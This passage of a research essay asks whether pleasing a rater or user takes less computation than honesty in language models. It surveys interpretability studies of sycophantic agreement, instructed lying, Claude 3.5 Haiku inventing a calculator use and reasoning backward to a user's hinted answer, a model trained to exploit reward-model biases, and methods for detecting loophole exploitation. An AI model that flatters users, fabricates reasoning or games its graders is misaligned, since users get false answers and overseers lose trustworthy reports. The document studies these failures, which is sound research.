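The faster reporter may still look for the diamond when it finds no shortcut, so it may contain much of the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging. If developers knew the shortcuts, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with them, then use the translator alone. Developers generally won't know the shortcuts in advance, so the researchers suggest having people, with AI help, find the shortcuts and the translator together. They think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force a typical dishonest reporter to use a translator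 internally.

### Predicting approval and getting it

Predicting whether the rater will approve a given answer differs from producing an answer she will approve. The difference matters a good deal when the answer could be any text, but hardly at all when the question is whether a diamond is in the room. That question has only two answers, so the simulator can predict which one a person would give and then give it.

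Producing an answer that the rater will approve can be much harder than predicting her verdict on a given answer. Suppose the question asks for two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051, and the rater has a calculator. If somebody proposes 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to predict her verdict. But a model that has to propose the numbers itself must find the factors, and a confident tone won't help. The cue policy misses nearly every time and the honest policy never does, so with b at 100, a at 0 and the other values as before, the honest policy does better whenever μ is above 0.15. An easy check can therefore make the verdict on a given answer easy to predict, while finding a correct answer remains the only practical way to get approval.

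With the drugs it may be the other way round. The rater's verdict on an unusual dose could be hard to predict, since it depends on whether she looks the dose up and which website she finds. But a model optimized for approval needn't propose an unusual dose. It can recommend a common one, in a calm tone, and add that the patient should talk to his doctor. Many answers would pass and the model needs only one, so it never has to predict the verdicts on the difficult cases.

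This also affects how much computation full simulation takes. A model that drafts an answer, simulates the rater's reaction and tries again has to run the simulation for every draft. At 8 units per simulation, four drafts take 32 units, not counting the writing. When μ = 1.2, that is exactly the point at which the simulating policy stops beating the honest one. A model whose first draft passes needs only one simulation, and a model that has learned what usually passes may need none.

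During training from ratings, a model tries different answers and a real rater reacts to them. Afterwards, the model can directly produce the kind of answer that scored well. If confident answers scored well, it will write confidently, and it doesn't have to represent a rater or predict what she will think.

Evolution produces similar results. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and males that try to mate with the flowers carry their pollen. The resemblance built up over generations because the wasps' behavior determined which flowers reproduced. The flowers don't contain a model of a wasp. A policy that pleases by habit would develop in much the same way, and it would use no computation to model the evaluator.

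During training, such a habit may look the same as a deliberate attempt to please, but the two should differ when the rater changes. If told that the next rater is a pharmacist who distrusts confident answers, a model that predicts raters could change its tone at once, while a model with only the habit would sound as confident as before until further training changed it. If a model works out the safe dose and then adjusts it for the rater, developers might also be able to recover the safe dose. A model that relies on cues alone may never have computed it.

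## What does a pretrained model already know about its raters?

In the comparison of the four policies, which used invented numbers, honesty lost its advantage once the error model (e) or the surface cues (S) needed little computation. How much computation these need in a real model depends largely on pretraining, because the model has already learned a great deal about people before a rater sees its first answer.

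### Learning about people from text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose a man writes on a health forum that his painkiller didn't work, so he took a second dose an hour later. A pharmacist who replies will probably warn him, while another patient may say he always does the same. The model predicts the next words better if it can tell who is writing and what that person is likely to get wrong. When a student makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, the third line is usually wrong too, so a model that predicts the correct third line scores worse than one that predicts the student's.

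Pretraining text also includes plenty of thanks, complaints, reviews and teachers' comments, which show how readers in general react. But hardly any of it records a rater's two-minute verdict on a chatbot's answer, so it offers very little material about raters in particular.

In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions the user stated, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later the writer nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no such tendency.

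Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested four pretrained models and nine later versions of them in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They showed each model a multiple-choice question alone, then again after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the sentence moved the odds from the model's own answer toward B. Every pretrained model already ranked sources, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the pretrained models agreed with their finished versions in 196 of 200 cases.

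The effects in the pretrained models were small, though. A professor's opinion moved the log-odds about one unit further (multiplying the odds by about 2.7) than a sentence that only mentioned the option, such as "One of the listed options is B". Across the models as a group, the bare mention had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so a good part of this apparent deference is just a tendency to repeat a recently mentioned letter.

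### Approval without preference training

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that any model trained to predict text already contains a general reward model, the kind developers normally train on people's preferences.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain somebody's choices. Suppose we treat writers as choosing each token in pursuit of some hidden reward. The best explanation of their choices then turns out to be the same fit to the text that next-token prediction already finds, and we can read the reward for each token off the model:

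r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to token a after text s, α is a scaling constant, V(s) is the reward still expected after s, and s′ is the text with the new token added. When we add up the rewards over a whole answer, every V term cancels except the first, which depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so the one with the higher total reward is the one the model was more likely to write.

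Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark where a reward model picks the better of two answers. Their method picked correctly 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained on preference data. It did well on chat (84.7%) but little better than chance on math (56.7%) and code (53.2%). On a second benchmark, built around the preferences of particular users, it averaged about 59%.

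A short description of the audience was also enough to change which answers the method's reward favored. The method predicted academic preferences 77% of the time when given an instruction written for them, but only 30% of the time when the instruction was written for entertainment.

However, these tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned as an assistant. Some of the preference knowledge may have come from that fine-tuning, so the near-tie doesn't show that pretraining alone supplies it. Choosing the better answer on RM-Bench also isn't evidence that a model can predict a rater who chooses the worse one.

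Even if the theory is entirely correct, the recovered reward explains why people wrote what they did, which only partly overlaps with what a rater approves. People tend to write things they consider good, but they also write forum posts and advertisements for other reasons. The reward does reflect truth to some degree. When Li and colleagues trained a math model using its own recovered reward, its average score on five math benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

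This signal needs almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates these probabilities to write. It therefore doesn't give the model a separate evaluation of its text. A model that writes the text it assigns the highest probability is already following this reward, without predicting how anyone would rate the text.

The rater-pleasing policy would still benefit if a weaker claim were true, that the model's internal states contain information from which approval is easy to predict. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the internal states of OLMo, Llama and Mistral models performed well at recovering reward signals. A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

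### Predicting choices and overestimating people

The largest test of whether language models can predict people comes from psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments and wrote them out as text. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict these choices and held back a tenth of the participants to test the resulting model, Centaur.

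The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what people actually did. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58, models that psychologists designed for the specific experiments scored 0.56, and Centaur scored 0.44. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 56%, 57% and 64% for the actual choice. Pretraining alone therefore brought Llama close to the psychologists' models on average.

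Centaur improved on Llama by adding roughly 100 million parameters, 0.15% of Llama's 70 billion. That is far more than the million Carlsmith allowed for representing a concept, though fewer might have been enough, since the number was fixed in advance. The new parameters sit alongside the existing layers, so Centaur predicts people better with almost no extra computation.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for a closer look at the data it learned from. Pirolli's objection matters a great deal for psychology but not much here, since a rater-pleasing policy only has to predict what the rater does. It matters more here that Centaur usually sees a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one, while a chatbot answering the drug question doesn't see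 the rater's earlier verdicts.

Centaur also improved less in absolute terms on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of its training. It typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for plain Llama. A rater trying to follow an argument is doing something closer to logical reasoning than to choosing between slot machines.

Models have even more trouble with people's mistakes when they have to predict them without special training. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of two gambles a person would choose, and compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems. A typical problem offers either a certain five dollars or a 50% chance of ten. They define a perfectly rational chooser as one who takes the gamble with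 the higher average payoff.

When told to reason in writing first, GPT-4o made predictions that correlated at 0.94 with this rational choice, while real people's choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had done.

The extra computation of written reasoning mostly brought GPT-4-Turbo's predictions closer to the rational choices, and only slightly closer to people's real ones. The predictions' correlation with the rational choices rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while their correlation with the real choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64.

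Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may partly explain this, because books and articles are corrected before a model is trained on them. They also found that people make the same assumption about one another. When GPT-4o inferred what somebody wanted from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's in the simpler of two settings. A model may therefore predict how a rater interprets somebody else's behavior better than it predicts the rater's own mistakes.

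The models in that study date from 2024. In a more recent working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more humanlike answers on tasks about preferences, but often rational ones on tasks about beliefs. The models were giving their own answers, not predicting other people's, so these results don't show whether newer models still overestimate people. They do suggest that we shouldn't expect a model to make humanlike errors just because it is more capable.

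If a model overestimates its rater, it will at first give her the true answer more often than would please her. It might work out that the fifth drug needs a low dose and predict that she would see why. Her rejections would then correct this prediction, much as Centaur's training corrected Llama's predictions. Pretraining may leave a rater-pleasing model with an overestimate of its rater that a fairly small adjustment can fix.

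### Do models predict a particular rater's mistakes?

An error model has to predict where raters go wrong, which is a different skill from predicting what most people like. A direct test would collect one person's verdicts on many answers that researchers already knew to be true or false, then measure how well the model predicted her verdicts in the cases she got wrong. No such test seems to have been published. The closest evidence is about disagreement among raters, and it suggests that models do best where raters agree.

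In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used the wording of offensive or toxic posts to predict how much raters would disagree about them. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual disagreement. But posts that divided raters into opposing camps were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated the split. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings per example and also found that models matched the average rating less well when raters disagreed.

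Essay grading shows a similar pattern. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that human raters gave the same grade 78% of the time on French essays that all the models graded correctly, but only 63% of the time on those that all the models got wrong.

Not knowing individual raters' quirks handicaps a rater-pleasing policy less than it may seem, because usually nobody tells the model which rater will see an answer. If one rater dislikes low doses and another dislikes high ones, the model can't tell whom to please, and their quirks affect every policy much as random mistakes would. Only mistakes that many raters share are worth learning, and these can be quite simple. When language models graded essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most of them erred almost entirely by scoring below the human label. Training could remove much of that error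 by teaching the model to add a constant to its scores.

One result from Yao and colleagues raises doubts about how well models handle other people's errors. They tested the opinion of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". If this stranger says the answer is B, B should become less likely. But no sentence pushed any of the 13 models away from the option it named. In the pretrained models, the stranger's opinion had about the same effect as a bare mention of the letter, and later training reduced that effect only slightly. The models made almost no use of the information that the stranger was usually wrong, which fits the finding, described in the next section, that models barely represent how expert a user is.

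An automated rater may be easier to predict than a person. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that developers usually make reward models by fine-tuning a large language model, which already has the understanding of meaning that rating requires. The model that writes the answer and the one that rates it may therefore have learned much the same things from similar text. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that current reward models judge whether reasoning has a complete and logical structure more than whether it is correct. A model must already keep track of that structure to write fluent explanations.

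### Knowing something and using it

The evidence so far is mostly about what a model has stored. Stored knowledge reduces description length, because training doesn't have to build a model of people from scratch. But it reduces computation at run time only if the model would compute the relevant features anyway when answering the question. A pharmacist may know how hurried nurses misread labels and still have to stop and think about whether one will misread this label.

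*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in some detail. It tests models on short stories about two people in a restaurant. Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what one of them believes is in a container. When the question is what Bob believes is in Carla's container, the right answer is that he doesn't know.

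To find out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct arrives at its answers, they ran it on pairs of slightly different stories and copied internal states from one run into the other. If copying a particular state changed the answer in the way their theory predicted, that was evidence of what the state contained. They worked with 80 examples that the model answered correctly, and found roughly this sequence:

1. While reading the story, the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
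2. It attaches the marks for the person and the container to the word for the drink, so that the three belong together.
3. When the question arrives, the model uses the person and container it mentions to find the mark of the right drink. It holds that mark at the end of the prompt from about layer 34 to layer 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses the mark to fetch the word itself, such as "coffee".

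If the model reads that Bob can see Carla, it records that too, and a further lookup retrieves what she did. It stores this information as it reads but works out what Bob believes only when asked. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can't predict the questions, so storing information for later lookup is more practical than working out every possible answer in advance.

The model therefore does the preparation in any case, but the lookup is extra. The lookup has to pass through about twenty layers in sequence, though much of that may not be specific to beliefs, since a question about what is really in the container would presumably need a lookup too. The stories are also very simple and state outright who saw what, whereas the prompt about the fifth drug doesn't mention a rater or what she can see.

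The results on professors and strangers show that some information about people affects a model's answers without a separate question about it. Yao and colleagues measured the models' preferences directly, after a single forward pass, and the professor's claim had already shifted them, although nobody had asked the models to consider whether professors are reliable. But in those experiments the claim was in the prompt and bore directly on the next token.

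To choose its next words, the model has to keep track of whether the answer sounds confident, how it is laid out, which drug names are common, and whether advice to see a doctor would normally come next. It needs this information even if nobody will rate the answer. It probably also represents how much the patient understands, because that affects which words to use. If these features predict the verdict of the rater with two minutes, using them takes hardly any additional computation.

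Predicting the rater's mistakes from general knowledge takes extra steps. Suppose she'll look up the fifth drug and reject any dose below the one on the leaflet. To anticipate this, the model has to consider that somebody will check the answer, infer that she has time to look up only one drug, recall the leaflet dose, and compare it with the dose the patient's kidneys can handle. The model may need to recall the leaflet dose to answer the patient's question anyway, but it doesn't need to think about how much time a rater has.

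Training can replace this route with a habit of giving the leaflet dose. Knowledge about people in general may help the model learn that habit sooner, but the model doesn't need that knowledge to follow the habit afterward. The features that predict approval with little computation are then mostly features of the answer. Anticipating an unusual mistake still takes further steps.

### Does fine-tuning reuse what is already there?

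The premise also requires that fine-tuning use what pretraining has built. The most direct evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which studied entity tracking, or remembering which thing goes with which. The circuit that did this in the pretrained model was still present after fine-tuning and worked the same way. The fine-tuned models performed better because they had extra components doing the same job. The study covered one task in three fine-tuned models, and the researchers say further tests are needed to show whether the result is typical.

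Centaur's results are consistent with reuse, because so few new parameters improved its predictions so much, but we can't identify the circuits behind those predictions from their accuracy alone. The stable ranking of sources is similar evidence. Pretrained models already rank a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training widened the differences in three of the families without changing the order much.

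Later training did make models more likely to give up correct answers when challenged. Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models they could test this way largely kept their answers, especially the ones they held firmly. The fine-tuned versions of these models gave up correct answers more often, however firmly they held them. When the user instead named a different option, every fine-tuned version of OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest correct answers.

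That could still be a kind of reuse, since the pretraining text includes many people who back down when somebody objects. But the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models backed down regardless of how confident they had been, so backing down seems to involve little assessment of whether the user might be right. It may therefore need very little computation, much less than predicting what this particular user believes.

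## What happens inside a model when it agrees with a wrong user?

When a model agrees with a user's wrong answer, it might have worked out the right answer first and then replaced it, or it might have adopted the user's answer without settling on its own. Both routes produce the same text, so researchers have to look at the model's internal states to tell them apart. The hope that a penalty on computation would discourage this agreement depends on the model taking the first route, where replacing the finished answer is an extra step.

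Researchers mostly look at attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Most of the models discussed here have 16 to 32 heads per layer, running in parallel. Researchers also use the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state partway through the layers into a prediction, as if the model had to answer at that point. They also use activation patching, which copies internal states from one run to another, as in the study of Bob's and Carla's drinks.

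### Does the right answer form first?

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Each question came after a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, from 46.6% for the most resistant model to 95.1% for the least resistant.

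These figures overstate how often the user's opinion turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and random guessing would match the user's option a quarter of the time.

The researchers applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, to see when the preference for the wrong answer appears. In the first ten layers, the model favored neither answer. At around layers 16 to 19, it began to favor the correct answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's wrong answer if it contained one.

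Wang and colleagues write that when the prompt includes the user's opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". So despite their paper's title, they found no finished answer for the opinion to override. If they are right, the model doesn't follow the honest policy to the end and then revise the result.

In a patching experiment, they copied states at layer 32 of Llama, the last layer, and found that the swap could induce or reduce agreement. But by the last layer the model has nearly finished computing the answer, so swapping the state there can't show how the answer arose.

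The user's stated expertise made little difference. Llama agreed with self-described beginners 48.7% of the time and with self-described experts 45.8%. Wang and colleagues report that expertise changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 points, but their detailed results show Pythia's rate rising from 51.3% with beginners to 58.5% with experts. Llama's internal states for beginners, intermediates and experts largely overlapped.

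Stated expertise mattered more when the researchers reworded the opinions in the third person, as someone else's ("A professor of computer science... and they believe..."). Agreement fell by 13.6 points on average, but it was higher when that person was an expert. Llama sided with a beginner 23.9% of the time and with an expert 35.3% of the time, and the other three instruction-tuned models sided with experts about 6 to 11 points more often than with beginners. In Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, three models answering medical questions also followed wrong hints more often as the stated authority of the source rose.

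If a model is aiming for the truth, its answers should depend on expertise, whoever has it, whereas a model aiming to please the user should respond more to the user's opinion than to the user's expertise. The results with first-person opinions look more like pleasing the user, but a simple habit of repeating what the user says would also produce them.

### Where the opinion enters

The most detailed account so far comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and ran each question in three versions:

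- In the plain run, the model sees only the question and its options, and correctly answers (D), helium.
- In the deceptive run, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches to (B).
- In the label-swapped run, there is no opinion, but the researchers exchange the two letters so that helium becomes (B). The model again answers (B), this time correctly.

The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered runs, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. Differences between these two runs therefore probably relate to the opinion, while whatever they share is probably part of ordinary answering.

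The researchers started from 2,476 questions in science, medicine and engineering, excluding subjects that mainly require multi-step calculation. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options, then tested whether a wrong opinion changed the model's answer. For Llama this happened on 32.8% of the questions, even though they tried all three wrong options and counted a question if any of them changed the answer. This is probably a fairer estimate than Wang and colleagues' of how often an opinion displaces knowledge.

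Next, they copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

recovered share = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered)

Here Δ is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score. As an invented example, suppose D scores 4 points higher than B in the plain run and 2 points lower in the deceptive run. If D scores 1 point higher after the patch, the recovered share is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or one half.

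In the label-swapped run of Llama, the recovered share stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, so the model retrieves its answer at layer 17 or later. In the deceptive run, the share started rising around layer 12. The opinion had reached the last token and begun to influence the outcome about five layers before the model retrieved any answer. The logit lens can't detect this, because the state at layer 12 doesn't yet favor any of the four letters.

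Patching individual heads revealed two groups. A few "opinion heads" in the earlier layers affect the answer in the deceptive run but barely affect it in the label-swapped run. A group of "retrieval heads" in the later layers affects the answer in both runs. The user's opinion changes which answer the retrieval heads fetch. Classifiers trained on these heads' output could identify the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run.

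| Model | Retrieval begins at layer (counting from 0) | Total layers | Agreement after patching opinion heads | Most accuracy regained by switching off one head | Most accuracy lost without an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 32 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 32 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 42 | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

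Agreement starts at 100% in these tests because the researchers selected questions on which the model agrees with the wrong user. In Llama, restoring just four attention heads to their outputs from a run without the opinion removed most of the agreement. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carried the opinion. In all three models, switching off a single opinion head brought back a fair number of correct answers, even with the wrong opinion still in the prompt. The model could still retrieve the correct answer, but the opinion had redirected the retrieval.

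### A pointer to the user's answer

Opinion heads do more than copy the letter the user mentioned. Chen and colleagues tested this in three ways. In the first test, they used trivia questions without lettered options. In the second, the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered. In the third, the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". In each test, eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were the same as before.

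The opinion heads don't seem to carry the answer itself either. When Chen and colleagues copied a retrieval head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became noticeably more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. They conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a reference, something like "the one the user named", which the retrieval heads then use to find the answer in the prompt. Such a reference doesn't need much room and resembles the pointer in Carlsmith's estimate.

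*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) found a similar mechanism when a passage in the prompt argued for a wrong answer. In four families of models, a few attention heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to. In a Llama 3 model, restoring only the attention pattern of the strongest of these heads raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 points. Restoring the head's entire output raised it by 47.3 points, so the passage persuades the model mostly by shifting that head's attention to a different option. Earlier heads that respond to keywords in the passage determine which option it shifts to.

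The same mechanism appeared when the models chose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to favor that page. No user had expressed a preference, so the mechanism evidently works without any prediction of how a person will react.

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), all five models also agreed more with an authority's wrong claim when it came after the question instead of before it, by up to 9.9 points, even though the wording was the same. This is easier to explain if models tend to follow the most recent suggestion in the prompt than if they predict what the user will approve of, since that prediction has no obvious reason to depend on where the claim appears.

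The heads also exist before any rater is involved. Seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads, and nine of its ten strongest retrieval heads, were already among the strongest in the pretrained model. Later training left the retrieval heads almost unchanged, but raised the average effect of the strongest opinion heads from 0.051 to 0.116 on the recovered-share scale. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues stated the wrong answer as a bare fact, because a pretrained model has no consistent representation of a user. Later training therefore seems to strengthen a general tendency to follow claims in the text.

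### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also object without offering an alternative, for example by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that the model then uses largely different heads than it does when the user states an opinion. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same in both cases. Several of the other six encoded the model's original, correct answer just before it gave a new one, which suggests that they suppress the original answer.

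This is closer to working out the truth and then changing it, because the model needs the correct answer in order to avoid it, though it has already written that answer in the conversation and can look it up there. The extra work is to suppress that answer and find a replacement without the user's help.

The models also differ more in this case than with stated opinions. Llama agreed with the wrong user on 38.6% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Gemma's low rate left only 12 usable examples, too few to analyze its attention heads.

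### Does the model register the mistake?

Even if the correct answer never ranks above the user's answer, the model may still detect that the user is wrong, because the logit lens only shows how the model ranks possible answers. Similarly, a person can know that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without remembering that Canberra is.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a small set of attention heads carries a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement in isolation and when a user presses the model to agree. When Pandey silenced these heads in Gemma 2 2B, agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy changed only from 69% to 70%.

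The signal therefore makes agreement less likely. A model that always agreed wouldn't need it, but a model that agrees only some of the time has to run the check whether or not it ends up agreeing. Meta's retraining of Llama from version 3.1 to 3.3 cut sycophancy tenfold, but these heads were still there. The retraining apparently changed how much the model deferred to the user more than whether it detected the mistake.

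Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found these heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably track whether an opinion is true, not what the opinion is. That seems right, but the two results are compatible, because one set of heads could encode what the user thinks while another encodes that it is false.

Wang and colleagues did not see the model form a strong preference for the correct answer, but Joswin and colleagues report that a late layer actively erases the correct answer, and does so more thoroughly when the wrong answer comes from a higher authority. This conflict is harder to reconcile, because a layer can only erase something that has already formed. The two groups used different questions and prompts, which may explain part of the difference. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, at least, the erasure can't be a loss of the underlying knowledge,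 because the right answer often returned once they switched off an opinion head.

### What agreeing adds to the computation

Ten opinion heads are about 1% of Llama's 1,024 attention heads. They run on every pass, whether or not the user has stated an opinion. Switching them off also slightly lowers accuracy on questions where the user gives no opinion, so they probably have other uses. The model does the same amount of arithmetic when it agrees with a wrong user as when it answers correctly, apart from reading the sentence that contains the opinion.

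On these questions, agreeing with a wrong user takes as many serial steps as answering honestly, and it doesn't require a second full computation. The user's opinion arrives at around layer 12. In both cases, the model retrieves an answer from layer 17 onward and still goes through all the remaining layers.

In the comparison of the four policies, following the user's opinion is a cue policy that takes about as much computation (S) as working out the truth (T). Penalizing computation, however heavily, doesn't favor either policy when both use the same amount, so training will favor whichever one the rater rejects less often.

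This may not hold for harder questions. Chen and colleagues' questions mostly test recall, which a model can do in one pass, and their models have at most nine billion parameters. Working out whether a man with weak kidneys can add a fifth drug takes much longer than recalling that helium is a noble gas, so adopting someone's opinion could save the model a lot of computation on such questions.

The users in these experiments also state what they believe, but the rater with two minutes doesn't tell the model that she will reject any dose below the one on the leaflet. A model would have to infer this to anticipate her rating, and none of these experiments measures how much computation that inference takes.

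### Making up a falsehood

Experiments on outright lying better support the idea that dishonesty takes extra steps. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B when it was asked simple factual questions with and without an instruction to lie.

Chat software inserts a few formatting markers between the user's message and the model's reply. When the model had to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Canberra" at the question mark, before these markers. At one of the markers it showed several candidate lies, including "Sydney" and "Perth". The model answered "Melbourne".

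Huan and colleagues then disabled parts of the model to see which ones the lie depended on. Averaged over 200 examples, the lie came together roughly as follows:

1. At the formatting markers, the model collects the subject of the question at around layer 10, and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12.
2. Processing in layers 1 to 15 at these markers combines them. When the researchers disabled it, the model often told the truth.
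3. The last token before the reply picks up the result at around layer 13.

Disabling the same parts had little effect on truthful answers. A similar pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 7B, in somewhat later layers. Switching off 12 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads reduced its lying to the level of its ordinary mistakes.

Lying therefore seems to require internal steps that telling the truth doesn't. But the markers appear in every conversation, and the model runs all its layers on them whether or not it lies. Huan and colleagues write that models "steal compute" at these tokens. Lying uses capacity that a truthful answer leaves mostly unused, so it wouldn't increase a penalty on total operations.

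Following any unusual instruction may also account for some of the extra computation. If the model can't read the word "lie", it will tell the truth even if making up a lie takes no extra computation. A better comparison would be an honest task that also rules out the obvious answer, such as naming Australia's largest city when the question mentions its capital.

Lying on instruction also differs from agreeing with a user, because a liar has to invent a plausible falsehood, whereas the user supplies one. If the rater wants the leaflet dose, the model's task is more like agreeing, since it can take the dose from the leaflet. It is more like lying if she distrusts the correct dose and nothing about her distrust suggests a different one, because the model then has to invent a dose she will accept.

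### When the truth is out of reach

In all these experiments the model could have given the right answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied a case where it couldn't. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly. Without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found signs only that it had guessed.

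When the user mentioned having worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model worked backward from that answer. The researchers traced how it divided the 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. (The actual value, in radians, is about 0.755.) Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gave the user's answer. When the researchers changed the hint, the model's written steps led to the new number. On a square root that it could compute, the model ignored the hints and reached the correct result every time.

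Here, pleasing the user takes much less computation than finding the truth, because the model does a single division instead of a cosine calculation it can't do internally. It still takes more computation than a plain guess, and probably more than stating that it can't compute the cosine. An honest policy can output "I don't know" when it can't find the answer, which takes little computation but may not earn the rater's approval.

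This is one example from one model, and the method leaves parts of the computation unexplained, including why the model attended to the hint. The example covers only what happens inside the model while it writes each step, so it doesn't show whether satisfying a grader makes the written reasoning shorter.

### A model that knows its evaluator's biases

Anthropic's researchers also examined a model that had to rely on what it had learned about its evaluator rather than on a user's stated opinion. Developers had trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem. The developers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that this training hadn't covered.

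The researchers found an internal feature, a pattern of activity they could tie to a concept, that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one when they showed the model the same text without the conversation format. The format alone was enough to activate the feature, so the model didn't need a separate step in each conversation to model its evaluator.

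The model used this knowledge mainly for biases it hadn't practiced in training. Training hadn't covered the extra verse, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of one from about 48% to 12%. Those features contributed only weakly to adding chocolate, which was part of training. Most of the influence there came from ordinary recipe-related features, so training had largely turned that bias into a habit. However, the model had learned about the unpracticed biases from documents that described them explicitly, which ordinary training on ratings doesn't provide.

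## In written reasoning, does satisfying the grader take more effort or less?

When a model reasons in text before it answers, we can measure its effort in tokens. On the drug question, an honest model might write two thousand tokens about kidney function and drug interactions. A rater-pleasing model might write fifty about what sounds sensible, or three thousand if it works out the dose and then considers how a rater will score it. Developers often train this kind of reasoning with an automatic evaluator, called a grader, which might be a program that compares the final answer with a stored one, a set of tests that code has to pass, or another language model.

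The length of a model's reasoning is a poor measure of the effort its answer needed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than correct ones, and that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. A model can also settle on an answer early and keep writing. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of the reasoning the model needed.

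### How early could the model have stopped?

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced a method called TRACE for catching models that exploit a loophole without mentioning it in their reasoning. They start from the idea that a model exploits a loophole when this is easier than solving the task, so it should be able to earn the reward early. The method works like this:

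1. The model writes out its full reasoning on a question.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at several points along its length.
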